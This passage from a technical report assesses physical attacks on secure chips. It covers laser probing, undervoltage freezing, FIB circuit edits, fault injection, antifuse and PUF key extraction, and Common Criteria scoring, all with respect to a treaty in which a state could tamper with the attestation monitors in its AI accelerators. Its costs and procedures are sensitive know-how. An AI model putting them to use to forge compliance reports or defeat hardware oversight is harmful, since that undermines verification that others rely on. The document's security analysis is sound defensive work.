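|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shares | Known | 65 minutes | $325 |
| 5 shares | Known | 108 minutes | $540 |
| 2 shares | Unknown | 24 hours | $7,200 |

Each extra share added about 20 minutes to this attack, whereas it should multiply the work of an attacker who relies on noisy measurements. When the team did not know where the key was, they took 12 snapshots at successive steps of the calculation. A program that searches for values consistent with the circuit's logic then found the key in under two hours. The prices exclude the time spent developing the method, and the team attacked circuits it had set up itself, with a clock it could stop.

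The need to stop the clock used to be a good objection, since many secure chips generate their clock internally. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025), again including Tajik, found a way to stop it indirectly. If the supply voltage drops suddenly to the right level, the chip freezes because its transistors become too weak to switch, but its registers keep their contents. The team used this on 28 nm FPGAs to extract secret data from a masked cryptographic circuit from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design. In the first version of the paper, imaging a one-bit register with the laser took about 35 minutes.

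They also read secrets by sending radio-frequency signals into the chip's power supply, because the stored bits affect how the signals reflect. This attack needs standard radio instruments instead of a laser microscope. But they first had to record 20,000 measurements on a practice device. A Prover could use a spare chip for this.

Tajik presented the general argument in a talk titled "Provably Secure, Practically Broken" at a meeting of specialists in Japan in March 2026. *Provable Security for Trustworthy Embedded Systems against Physical Attacks* (Hara and Nikova, 2026) summarises the argument as follows. The proofs assume that an attacker has a fixed number of probes and cannot move them within one clock cycle, but neither assumption holds once the attacker can stop the clock and scan the whole circuit. Tajik wants designers to concentrate instead on hardware that detects and responds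 to physical attacks.

Masking is still mathematically correct, and it still blocks cheaper attacks that only measure power use. The participants also noted that the new attacks need careful tuning and long measurements. A treaty could not rely on either requirement to stop a state with years to work, though 35 minutes per bit would add up if the attacker had to repeat the attack on every accelerator.

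### Changing the circuit

Reading a key lets the Prover forge reports, but an attacker who can alter the circuit may not need the key. A focused ion beam (FIB) tool cuts wires by firing a narrow stream of ions that knocks atoms out of the chip's surface. If the operator adds a suitable gas, the beam deposits metal from it and can make a new connection. Chip makers use FIB tools to test a correction before paying for a new production run.

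Helfmeier and colleagues used a FIB from the back of the die to set a chip's security and configuration fuses to any value they chose. An equivalent edit to an accelerator might disconnect its monitor or force the monitor to output "compliant". Krachenfels and colleagues consider FIB editing a practical way to cut off an internal clock, although they did not need it for their experiment.

Editing an accelerator for use in a data centre would be harder than editing a smart card for a few hours of measurements. The attacker would have to thin a very large die without cracking it, make the edit, and refit a cooler that can remove more than a kilowatt of heat. The modified chip would then have to run for months and pass any inspection. None of the attacks described here involved returning a large processor to normal service, so they are weak evidence of how often such an operation would succeed.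 Each chip also has to be edited separately, which makes FIB editing more useful for learning how to defeat a design than for modifying a whole fleet.

Fault injection briefly disrupts a circuit's behaviour without altering its wiring. A brief dip in voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light can flip a bit or make a processor skip an instruction. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced the winners of a contest to break its RP2350 microcontroller, which has built-in detectors for such disturbances. One winner, Kévin Courdesses, got the chip to run unauthorised code by using a home-built laser system to disturb it through its back during a signature check. The RP2350 costs about a dollar and is much simpler than an accelerator, but the contest showed that fault injection does not always require an expensive laboratory.

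### Shields and sensors on the die

Tarnovsky's attack defeated a mesh on the front of a chip, but an attacker can avoid the mesh altogether by entering through the back. Krachenfels and colleagues explain that conventional silicon light sensors do not detect the infrared light used for probing there, because each photon carries too little energy to release electrons in silicon. An opaque coating does not help much either, because the attacker can scrape it off without consequences.

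Krachenfels and colleagues think an active coating would do better, since the chip's circuits would detect its removal. They also suggest voltage regulators on the chip, to keep the attacker's ripple away from the transistors, and temperature sensors to detect heating by the laser. At the 2026 meeting in Japan, participants judged that metal shielding on the back of the die offers limited protection, particularly against magnetic fields and where the structure leaves gaps. They thought changes in capacitance might reveal thinning of the silicon.

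Sensors are only useful if the chip can act on their alerts. When Mitard and colleagues froze their first AMD chip, its circuit for detecting a stopped clock worked, but the chip failed to overwrite the secret because the overwriting logic was also frozen. A fast enough drop in voltage also got past the chip's built-in voltage sensor. In the 2026 version of the work, the team bypassed the sensors built into Microchip's PolarFire chips and OpenTitan's alert handler, which responds to threats. The OpenTitan result is awkward for a treaty because rival states would find an open design easiest to inspect.

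Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) acknowledges that the attack affects PolarFire. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* says that the technique can in general work on any chip without an effective response to a voltage drop. The researchers built a fix that does not need a running clock to clear the secret, and it withstood their attack. AMD expects the fix to work but has not confirmed this.

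The test boards made the attack easier. The AMD boards gave direct access to the chip's core power supply and had no capacitors to slow the drop in voltage, and the team removed most of the capacitors from the Microchip board. A large accelerator has far more capacitance in and around its package, including some on the die that cannot be unsoldered, so a sudden drop would probably be harder to produce. Mitard and colleagues did not test a large accelerator. Their other suggested defences include burying the power connections inside the circuit board and surrounding the board with a tamper-sensitive enclosure, for which they cite the B-TREPID envelope. The chip's defences would then depend partly on the enclosure, which the attacker is assumed to have already defeated.

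### Whether newer chips help the defender

Smaller transistors make optical probing harder, because the wavelength of light limits how small a detail a microscope can resolve. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) puts the best resolution at about 200 nm, achieved with a special lens pressed against the silicon. In a denser chip, the laser spot covers more neighbouring circuits and their signals mix. Designers can also make the sensitive circuits hard to find.

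This has slowed attackers less than one would expect from the numbers. Krachenfels and colleagues note that failure analysts had already used optical probing on 10 nm chips, and that visible light can give a higher resolution than infrared. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) reports that Intel had imaged the logic state of individual inverters, the simplest logic circuits, at 14 nm. Even so, most published attacks that recovered secrets by laser were on chips of 28 nm or older, several generations behind the accelerators now in production.

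Backside power delivery could help more. Until recently, power and signals both ran through wiring on the front of the chip. This design moves the power wires to the back, where they cover the transistors with metal. Electronics360 reports that this removes the access that analysts relied on for infrared probing and FIB work. Researchers at NVIDIA and the X-ray company Sigray, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, also expect it to "greatly reduce the usefulness" of infrared techniques. Intel already uses backside power delivery in its 18A process, and TSMC plans to introduce it with its A16 process, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. NVIDIA's current accelerators are made with earlier TSMC processes and do not have this protection.

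It may not last long, because manufacturers have to debug these chips too. Intel engineers have built a new set of probing and preparation methods for them, presented at a conference in November 2025 in *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025). At the same conference, *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), from TSMC and the instrument maker Thermo Fisher, covered electron-beam probing of an A16 device. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes how faults in a 2 nm chip were located by detecting heat from its transistors, and a way of removing layers through the power metal. The NVIDIA and Sigray researchers are trying X-rays, which pass through the metal.

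All of this work aims to find defects, and a method that locates a faulty circuit cannot necessarily read a secret from a working one. An attacker would also have to cut through the power wires without shutting down the circuit they supply. Backside power should therefore make attacks harder for some years, especially for anyone who has to rent equipment. It gives less protection against a state whose own manufacturers make such chips, because those manufacturers will have the new instruments first.

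Better software helps attackers. *Trojan Awakener* describes how researchers combined laser imaging with deep learning to read a key from a microcontroller's memory without first working out the chip's layout. At the Japanese meeting, Jeyavijayan Rajendran of Texas A&M University discussed using reinforcement learning to choose where to inject faults. Participants also heard of AI-generated attacks that evaded several defences at once. They thought people would still be needed to set up probes and take measurements, although they expected some automation there too. If so, AI will reduce the cost of developing an attack more than the cost of carrying it out on each chip.

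Building accelerators from several dies also creates new places to attack. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) considers physical attacks on such systems realistic, though most existing experiments on language models used ordinary single-die chips. The wires between dies are wider than those within a die, so an attacker may find them easier to reach.

### What states may be able to do in secret

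Published attacks set a minimum for what a state can do. As with HSM enclosures, the lack of a published attack on a 3 nm accelerator is only weak evidence that attacking one is hard, since university groups choose targets they can afford to destroy and are free to write about.

In 2015 *The Intercept* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that researchers working with the CIA had studied how to extract a key from Apple's processors, both from electromagnetic emissions and by physically taking the chips apart. The documents did not reveal whether the researchers succeeded. RAVEN's published goals likewise show what US intelligence agencies wanted a decade ago, but not what they use now.

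Secrecy also hides failures, so assuming that a state can do anything physics allows would be a mistake. Government laboratories face the same cracked dies and drifting lasers as universities, and an attack that works on ten chips may not work on ten thousand. For a treaty, the most useful missing figures are the time per chip and the proportion of chips that still work afterwards. The public experiments on small chips give little basis for estimating either for an accelerator.

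## Laboratory attacks on keys stored in silicon

An attacker who wants only a chip's key may not need a working chip. Any key that survives without power must be stored as a physical difference between 0s and 1s. A Prover can look for that difference in an unpowered spare chip, with no sensors running and no deadline. This matters for AI accelerators because NVIDIA burns each accelerator's Device Identity Key into fuses.

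### What remains when the power is off

*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reviews the memories that designers use for keys. A fuse records a bit by breaking a connection, and an antifuse does so by making one. SRAM is the fast memory built into almost every processor.

| Where the key is | What remains without main power | Published ways to read it |
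|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM, fixed in the wiring at the factory | The wiring pattern | Strip the layers and photograph them |
| Laser and metal fuses | A cut or melted strip of metal | Optical or electron microscope |
| Silicide fuses | A gap in the metal-rich coating of a silicon strip | Electron microscope |
| Antifuses | A puncture in an insulating film about 1 nm thick | Transmission electron microscope, fine needles or FIB |
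| Flash | Trapped electric charge | Electron microscope, on a 350 nm chip |
| Battery-backed SRAM | The stored bits, while the battery lasts | Heating with a laser |
| SRAM PUF | Small differences between transistors, but no key | Reading the memory after the chip starts |

A transmission electron microscope can show the hole in an antifuse's thin film. Many engineers had thought antifuses were the exception in this list because an ordinary electron microscope cannot resolve the hole, and one supplier advertised that reading even a few bits was "virtually impossible". However, Zonenberg and colleagues estimated that each sample would take about a day and cost about $3,000. At that price, reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars, even if the attacker knew exactly where it was.

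### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi ran a contest to extract a secret from the antifuses where its RP2350 chip stores keys. Zonenberg and colleagues at the security firm IOActive succeeded with a focused ion beam (FIB), which they used mainly as a microscope. The beam deposits charge on the memory's exposed contacts. The charge drains away through punctured antifuses, so their contacts look bright, while contacts that hold their charge look dark. One image shows many bits at once.

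The team needed two practice chips and about three days to work out how the memory was arranged. After that, they needed only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on the focused ion beam (FIB). They read one block of 4,096 bits in about an hour, not counting most of the preparation. A university laboratory rents out a FIB for $200 an hour, plus $165 for staff assistance.

The method is limited because two bits share each contact, and the image shows only whether at least one of them is 1. If one of the two rows is empty, the attacker gets the whole key from the other. Zonenberg and colleagues think one row is often empty because of the way the RP2350 divides its memory into pages. If both rows held random 256-bit keys, there would still be roughly 2^176 likely candidates for either one, far too many to search. Designers can also defend against the method by storing the opposite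 of each bit in the neighbouring row, so that every contact looks the same. IOActive's team regards this as a stopgap because the team is working on ways to read the rows separately.

The team demonstrated the attack on one memory design, made by TSMC at 40 nm. They argue that the same physics applies to antifuses from other foundries and generations, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The attack also destroys the chip, because the preparation grinds away most of its wiring.

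Other contestants left the silicon in place. *Security through Transparency* describes five fault-injection attacks on a locked RP2350. The attacks reactivated disabled processor cores and debugging ports, started unverified firmware and gave access to sensitive data. One contestant's fault attack, made public in December 2024, also extracted the contents of the antifuses. An attack that leaves the chip working is much more useful to a Prover, because the Prover gets the key and can still use the accelerator.

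### Reading a key that a battery keeps alive

Battery-backed memory has an advantage over fuses because a device that detects tampering can erase it. The HSMs described earlier rely on this. But the memory stays powered when the rest of the chip is off, so an attacker can measure it while the chip's other defences have no power.

*Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a 20 nm Xilinx FPGA that stored a 256-bit key for decrypting its configuration. A laser warmed the memory through the back of the chip, one spot at a time, while an amplifier measured the current from the battery supply. Warming a transistor changes that current slightly, in a pattern that depends on the stored bit.

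The team needed about seven hours to find the memory and work out which cell held which bit. Reading a key then took less than 15 minutes. At $300 an hour, including an operator, the initial work cost $2,100 and each further key cost about $75. They did not have to thin or open the chip, because its package already exposed the back of the silicon. Their software recovered all seven test keys without an error.

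The attack was easier because the memory cells were large. Each was about 3 micrometres across, roughly ten times the size expected of ordinary memory in that generation, probably because the designers wanted reliability and a long battery life. Lohrke and colleagues estimate that their equipment could read cells down to about 2 micrometres, or 0.6 micrometres with a special lens. They calculate that the attack could work on 5 nm chips if designers keep the key cells proportionally as large. But they warn that newer transistor designs may respond differently to heat, and a maker of accelerators could choose smaller cells.

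The same team proposed a cheap defence that adds random noise to the battery current. At the higher of two noise settings, the image no longer showed even the outline of the memory, although the team had increased the laser power and averaged five scans. The battery would still last an estimated eleven years with this circuit, not counting the power used by the noise source. The defence was a prototype outside the chip, and the team did not report testing it against a prolonged attack.

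### How start-up noise becomes a stable key

A PUF derives the key from physical differences between chips instead of storing it. In an SRAM cell, two small circuits hold each other in one of two states, 0 or 1. Slight mismatches between the transistors bias the cell toward one state when it powers on. Most cells settle into the same state every time, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip.

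Some cells are so evenly balanced that their starting value changes from one power-up to the next. *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024), an article from Synopsys, a chip design company that sells the technology, puts the average noise below about 15%. A cryptographic key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the errors using helper data, which it records once at the factory and can store openly.

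A toy version with two key bits repeats each bit five times and combines the result with five start-up values using ⊕, which gives 1 when its inputs differ.

| Step | First key bit | Second key bit |
|---|---|---|
| Key bit | 1 | 0 |
| Key bit repeated | 11111 | 00000 |
| Start-up values at the factory | 01101 | 11010 |
| Helper data: repeated bit ⊕ start-up values | 10010 | 11010 |
| Start-up values later, with one error each | 01001 | 11011 |
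| Later values ⊕ helper data | 11011 | 00001 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |

The first block of helper data, 10010, does not reveal the key bit. The bit could be 0 with start-up values of 10010 or 1 with start-up values of 01101, and these are equally likely if the cells start as 0 and 1 equally often. If 70% of cells started as 1, though, a key bit of 1 would be more than twice as likely as 0. Real designs must therefore correct for such bias.

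Five repetitions are also far too few. With 15% noise, a majority vote would get about 2.7% of the bits wrong, and a 256-bit key would be correct only about once in a thousand attempts. Synopsys uses more efficient codes and about a kilobyte of SRAM, or 32 cells per key bit. Bijnens and van der Leest report an average failure rate below one in a trillion.

### Weak and strong PUFs

An SRAM PUF is a "weak" PUF, a term that refers to the number of inputs it can respond to. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, explains that a weak PUF has very few pairs of inputs and outputs, known as challenges and responses, and typically produces a key. With a strong PUF, which has a very large number of pairs, a Verifier could record some of them before delivery and later check whether the device still gives the right responses, without any key in the device.

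The best-known strong design is the arbiter PUF. Two signals race through a chain of stages, the challenge determines their paths, and the response records which signal arrives first. A chain of 64 stages has 2^64 possible challenges, but anyone who learns 65 numbers describing the chip's delays can predict every response. This is because the delays add up, so the response is 1 whenever **w** · **φ** > 0, where **w** contains those 65 numbers and **φ** is a list of +1s and −1s calculated from the challenge.

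In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on a few thousand challenge–response pairs from a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF, and it then correctly predicted about 99% of new responses. They also modelled more complicated designs that combine several chains of stages, though these required many more pairs. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues note in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that an attacker may be unable to collect enough pairs if the device restricts access to them.

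A Berlin group that included Tajik found a way around such restrictions. Transistors emit a few photons when they switch. By timing this light through the back of a 180 nm programmable chip, the group measured the delays inside an arbiter PUF to within 6 picoseconds. They could then solve for the PUF's behaviour directly, from the minimum number of measurements and without seeing its challenges or responses. The method also works on designs that combine several chains. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues acknowledge in *No Place to Hide* that it becomes harder on newer chips, which run at lower voltages and so emit less light.

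Bellemare concludes that nobody has yet shown a strong PUF to be secure, whereas weak PUFs are in wide commercial use. Ferens, Dushku and Kosta, who surveyed 222 papers on PUF modelling, also see many open questions about where PUFs are suitable. A treaty device would be safer with a weak PUF and conventional digital signatures, since modelling attacks need many different responses to learn from.

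### Is there anything to read?

Synopsys argues that an attacker can find nothing in an unpowered chip with an SRAM PUF, because the key does not exist until the chip needs it. This is an improvement over fuses. IOActive's method would not recover a key from an SRAM PUF, because it strips away the wiring that the memory needs to start up and produce the values from which the key is derived. But the Prover owns the chip and can switch it on at any time.

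In *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues read the start-up values of SRAM with a heating laser much like the one in the later FPGA attack. They captured about 500 bytes in one scan of a roughly 600 nm microcontroller, and about 900 bytes from a 300 nm one. The method also worked on registers, which hold small amounts of data while a processor uses it.

An attacker who has the start-up values can make a second chip produce them. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, used a FIB to alter individual transistors in another chip of the same type, so that its cells started in the same states as the original's. The altered memory still worked normally. This was the first physical clone of an SRAM PUF, but the method would be slow to repeat at scale, because a kilobyte contains 8,192 cells and the attacker would have to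 edit about half of them, assuming the others already started correctly. Cook, Thompson and colleagues cloned another type, the ring-oscillator PUF, by ageing selected parts of an FPGA.

A Prover would rarely need a physical clone. Once it knows the start-up values, it can calculate the key with the helper data and use that key in software. Cloning matters mainly because it undermines the claim that the chip is "unclonable", and because a Verifier unaware that cloning is possible might accept a correct response as proof that it came from the original chip.

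PUFs also provide less tamper evidence than their promoters once suggested. Helfmeier and colleagues cite work in which an attacker could remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM PUF. Customers want a PUF to give the same key in hot and cold weather and after years of use, and a design that tolerates these changes will also tolerate some tampering. The group argues that against a fully invasive attacker, such a PUF "adds only a layer of obfuscation".

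The makers have not conceded this. Bijnens and van der Leest say that specialised laboratories and customers' security teams attacked the Synopsys PUF with electron microscopes, lasers, FIBs and probes, and none succeeded. Their article does not name the laboratories or give the attackers' time and budget, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they tried. Nedospasov and colleagues built their own simple PUFs on old microcontrollers, without the protections in a commercial product. Their results show that an attacker can read SRAM start-up values, but not that every commercial PUF is equally exposed.

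*The Competitive Advantage of SRAM PUF Technology* (Schrijen and van der Leest, 2025) reports that more than a billion devices contained the Synopsys PUF by July 2025. Synopsys also designed the antifuse memory that IOActive's team read, and its answer to that attack is a product that encrypts the data in the antifuses with a key from the PUF. This would defeat the attack as published, because the image would show only encrypted data. It also makes everything in the antifuses depend on the PUF key.

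### The key has to appear somewhere

To sign an attestation, a chip must bring its key, or values calculated from it, into circuits that can do the arithmetic. This applies to every storage method in the table. Even a PUF in an enclosure wall is vulnerable, since an attacker might tap its digitised measurements from a single wire before the device turns them into a key, according to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025).

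*No Place to Hide* demonstrates an optical probing attack on a 60 nm FPGA. The test circuit used a PUF key to unlock a second key, and the researchers read both from the registers. The keys were only 8 bits long, and the researchers had designed the circuit and knew roughly where to look. They also restarted the calculation repeatedly to get a clear signal. Some commercial chips count restarts and erase the key after too many, which would stop this version of the attack.

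Synopsys reduces the key's exposure by creating it only when needed and by masking the calculation. AMD also calls it best practice to keep keys in registers only for a limited time. These measures work well against an attacker who needs many repetitions, but less well against the freezing attack by Mitard and colleagues, which keeps a register's contents in place for as long as the imaging takes. The attacker has to freeze the chip while the key is present, but a Prover with thousands of identical accelerators can practise the timing. Whether the attack would extract a key from a current commercial PUF depends on how that product handles a sudden loss of voltage.

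Storing no key on the chip while it is powered off rules out the simplest destructive attacks and forces the attacker to work on a running chip, where sensors have some chance of responding. The attacker may still be able to read the key, and the circuits that use the key need at least as much protection as the memory that holds it.

### One chip at a time, or the whole fleet

If every accelerator has its own random key, an attacker has to repeat the attacks on antifuses, battery-backed memory and PUFs for each chip. The attacker also has to model a strong PUF separately for each chip, because every chip has different delays. The attacker can reuse knowledge of where the key is and how to read it. Acquiring that knowledge took about three days in IOActive's attack and seven hours in the attack on battery-backed memory.

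Some attacks can be repeated on many chips without much difficulty. At the rate Lohrke and colleagues reported, reading 10,000 battery-backed keys would take 2,500 hours of instrument time and cost $750,000. Ten instruments running around the clock could finish in less than two weeks. The antifuse attack would be far more expensive. If each technician prepared one chip a day, 10,000 chips would take 40 technicians a year, and the Prover would also lose 10,000 accelerators and have to explain the loss to the Verifier. Both estimates assume that an attack on a small chip works just as well on an accelerator.

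Extracting a key does more damage when many chips share it. The Xilinx FPGA can store its battery-backed key in encrypted form, which makes a stolen copy harder to use. But the key that decrypts it is built into the wiring and is the same in every chip of the family, so an attacker who extracts it removes the extra protection from all of them (a class break). Schrijen and van der Leest warn that attackers can recover such built-in keys by reverse-engineering a few samples. The same danger arises if a manufacturer gives every accelerator the same firmware decryption key, even if each one has its own identity key.

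A class break could also occur at the factory. A manufacturer that generates identity keys on its own computers and burns them into fuses may keep a list, and anyone who steals the list can impersonate every chip on it. A chip can avoid this by generating its own key and exporting only the public half, which lets others check signatures but not create them. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in its phones, starts from a random number generated on the chip, according to Bellemare. A chip that does this must store the result in memory such as fuses, but a PUF removes the need for that storage. In either case, the Verifier would have to confirm that the factory had not added a circuit that leaks the key as the chip creates it.

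## What the highest smart card certification means

Laboratories that evaluate smart cards use the Common Criteria score for attack potential to decide whether a chip passes or fails against attacks like these. AVA_VAN.5 is the highest level of this vulnerability analysis, and European rules already require it for the chips in identity documents. Negotiators could in principle require it for the security processor in every AI accelerator.

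### How evaluators score an attack

In the general Common Criteria method, evaluators score an attack once. For smart cards, they give separate scores for finding the attack and repeating it, as GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) explains. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, justified a special scoring table for smart cards partly on the grounds that powerful attacks on them can be inexpensive.

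The rules come from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which European certification bodies maintain through SOG-IS. The EU adopted them for its own scheme, the EUCC, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA (2025) has separate rules for HSMs and other electronics inside an enclosure.

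Finding an attack includes all the work up to the first success, such as building the equipment. ENISA assumes that the attacker then writes a script that someone else uses to repeat the attack on another device. It treats this as the worst case because rival criminals may not share what they know. A government laboratory would routinely share that knowledge.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating the attack |
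|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour: 0/0; under a day: 1/3; under a week: 2/4; under a month: 3/6; over a month: 5/8; over four months: 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0/0; proficient: 2/2; expert: 5/4; experts in several fields: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0/0; restricted: 2/2; sensitive: 4/3; critical: 6/5; critical+: 9/* |
| Access to samples | Under 10 chips: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
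| Equipment | None: 0/0; standard: 1/2; specialised: 3/4; bespoke: 5/6; several bespoke types: 7/8 |
| Open samples (finding only) | Public or not required: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 5; critical: 9 |

A proficient attacker can follow a written procedure, while an expert can invent one or operate an instrument such as a focused ion beam (FIB). Restricted knowledge is information a developer shares with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement, and critical+ knowledge is information only a few people inside the company have. Equipment is generally standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.

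Open samples are chips on which an evaluator can run test software or switch off some protections. They save time, but a real attacker may not be able to get them. Evaluators who use them therefore also estimate the attack's score without them, and normally take the lower score.

An asterisk marks a requirement that is not practical for the attacker. One asterisk gives the attack the top rating, whatever its other points. Otherwise the evaluator adds the two columns. A total of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with "basic" attack potential. The "enhanced-basic" band runs from 21 to 24, "moderate" from 25 to 30, and "high" from 31 upwards. The product gets no rating if the total is below 16.

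### Scoring a laser attack

Hériveaux's *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* describes one attack in enough detail to fill in most of the table. The target was Microchip's ATECC508A, a small chip that stores secrets for other devices, including the Coldcard Bitcoin wallet. The chip had no public certification. Hériveaux works for Ledger, which makes competing wallets.

Hériveaux opened the package from the back and fired an infrared laser at the chip while it ran the check that protects a stored secret. A well-timed pulse made the check fail. In a day-long automated run of 343,617 tests, some pulses overwrote the secret he was trying to read, and the laser work destroyed two chips before he succeeded. After refining the settings, he extracted the secret from a new chip in less than two minutes of testing.

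| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating the attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a month | 3 | Less than a day, including opening the package | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient, with a script | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public datasheet | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access to samples | Probably fewer than ten | 0 | One | 0 |
| Equipment | Laser workstation (specialised) | 3 | Laser workstation (specialised) | 4 |
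| Open samples | Not required | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| Total | | 11 | | 9 |

The total is 20, at the top of the "basic" band. Another evaluator might score it higher. Hériveaux does not say exactly how many chips he broke while learning to configure them, so the sample count could earn a point. The evaluator could also argue that the milling machine and the laser are distinct enough to count together as bespoke equipment, and that repeating the attack still takes an expert. Those changes would bring the total to 27, four points short of "high".

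A seven-point spread is wide on a scale where the whole "moderate" band covers six points. ENISA has the developer, the laboratory and the certification body discuss the final number, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip scores between 28 and 32 on the same table. He needed six months to develop it but only six or seven hours to repeat it, according to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (2010). The exact score depends on how many chips he used up and whether the evaluator applies the step for work that takes over four months. An attack by one specialist with a FIB could therefore score on either side of the threshold for the highest rating.

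### What a pass allows

To award AVA_VAN.5, a laboratory must find no practical attack that scores below 31. It can know of a working attack that scores 33 and still pass the product. The scoring rules therefore support a narrower claim than the one in *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), by the industry association Eurosmart, which calls the level key to demonstrating that nobody can tamper with a card's software using state-of-the-art methods, skills and equipment.

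A state could easily afford such an attack. Suppose a team of experts from several fields spends half a year developing a method, using several kinds of bespoke instrument, public information and a handful of chips. That scores 20 points. If one expert with one bespoke instrument can then repeat the attack in less than a day, that adds 13 points, and the product passes with 33. If the attack worked equally well on accelerators, 30 such instruments could extract the keys from 10,000 of them in under a year.

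The top band has no upper limit, so a product gets the same rating at 31 points as at 76, the sum of the largest numbers in the table.

Evaluators also have limited time. ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip, and one to three on a product that uses an already certified chip. Evaluators may extrapolate to longer attacks if they have measurements to justify it, but the highest time category in the table starts at four months, so an attack that takes five months to develop gets the same 6 points as one that takes two years.

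ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit on how long a practical attack can take, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in about that time. An attack that takes longer automatically gets the top rating. A Prover might still find a four-year project worthwhile if it expected later accelerators to use the same security processor.

The scale also gives little weight to the size of the attacker's laboratory. An attack that needs several kinds of bespoke instrument scores only 2 points more in each column than an attack that needs one. The number of identical instruments does not affect the score, although it determines how quickly a state could attack all the chips in its fleet.

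The limits on samples would also favor a Prover. For a chip in mass production, an attack counts as impractical if finding it takes at least 2,000 chips or repeating it takes at least 500. The limits are lower for smaller production runs, falling to 1,025 and 248 for a run of 20,000 chips. A state with 100,000 accelerators could use up 2,000 finding an attack and keep 98% of them.

Insider knowledge affects the rating most. An attack that depends on critical+ design information earns 9 points for finding the attack. If repeating the attack also requires that information, or if the information never leaves the developer's most secure systems, the product automatically gets the top rating. ENISA reasons that modern design files are so large, and so dependent on the developer's own tools, that even an insider would probably attract attention while extracting what an attacker needs. This reasoning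 makes sense for a criminal who has to bribe an engineer, but the 9 points don't apply to a Prover that already has the files.

Publishing the design so that both sides could inspect it would also lower the score. The chip's physical defences would then have to make up for the points lost by no longer keeping the design secret.

These rules suit the customers evaluators wrote them for. ENISA gives the example of a card whose issuer cancels its keys within days of a reported loss, which makes even a week-long attack impractical. Cancelling keys this way would not stop a Prover from attacking its own accelerator, because the Prover would not report it stolen.

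### EUCLEAK

A high rating is also reliable only if the laboratory found the easiest attack. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a paper from the chip security testing company NinjaLab, described an attack that evaluators had missed for 14 years. The flaw was in a cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its security chips, and it exposed the private keys that those chips use for digital signatures.

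The signature method is ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret random number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *r* is a public number calculated from *k*, and *N* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key: *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

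To sign, the chip has to calculate *k*⁻¹. The time Infineon's program took for this step varied with the number it was inverting, and the differences showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had tried to disguise *k* by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short to protect *k*.

Roche first studied a cheap smart card from Feitian that contained a similar Infineon chip. He could load his own programs onto this card and choose its keys, so he could compare the emissions with calculations whose answers he knew. He worked on this over two years, with long pauses, and at one point gave up. In spring 2024 he extracted keys first from the Feitian card and then from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to online accounts.

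The attacker has to open the YubiKey's plastic case and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes while it signs. Roche did not have to open the chip's own package, so a mesh on the die would not have helped. The calculations afterwards took about 24 hours, and he thinks better software could reduce this to less than an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey, which added about €30,000, but he believes the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker must make new recordings for each key.

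The attack scores roughly 22 to 26 on ENISA's table. An expert with specialised equipment took more than a month to find it, and someone with a script might need about a day to repeat it. A laboratory that had found the flaw could not have awarded AVA_VAN.5.

Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for the security chips in computers and AVA_VAN.5 for the others. Certification bodies also approved nearly 30 smaller updates to existing certificates. Many certificates were for later versions of products that had already passed, and one pair of closely related chips accounts for seven, so these were not 80 independent searches. But the laboratories could read the library's source code, while Roche had to reconstruct the relevant part from emissions.

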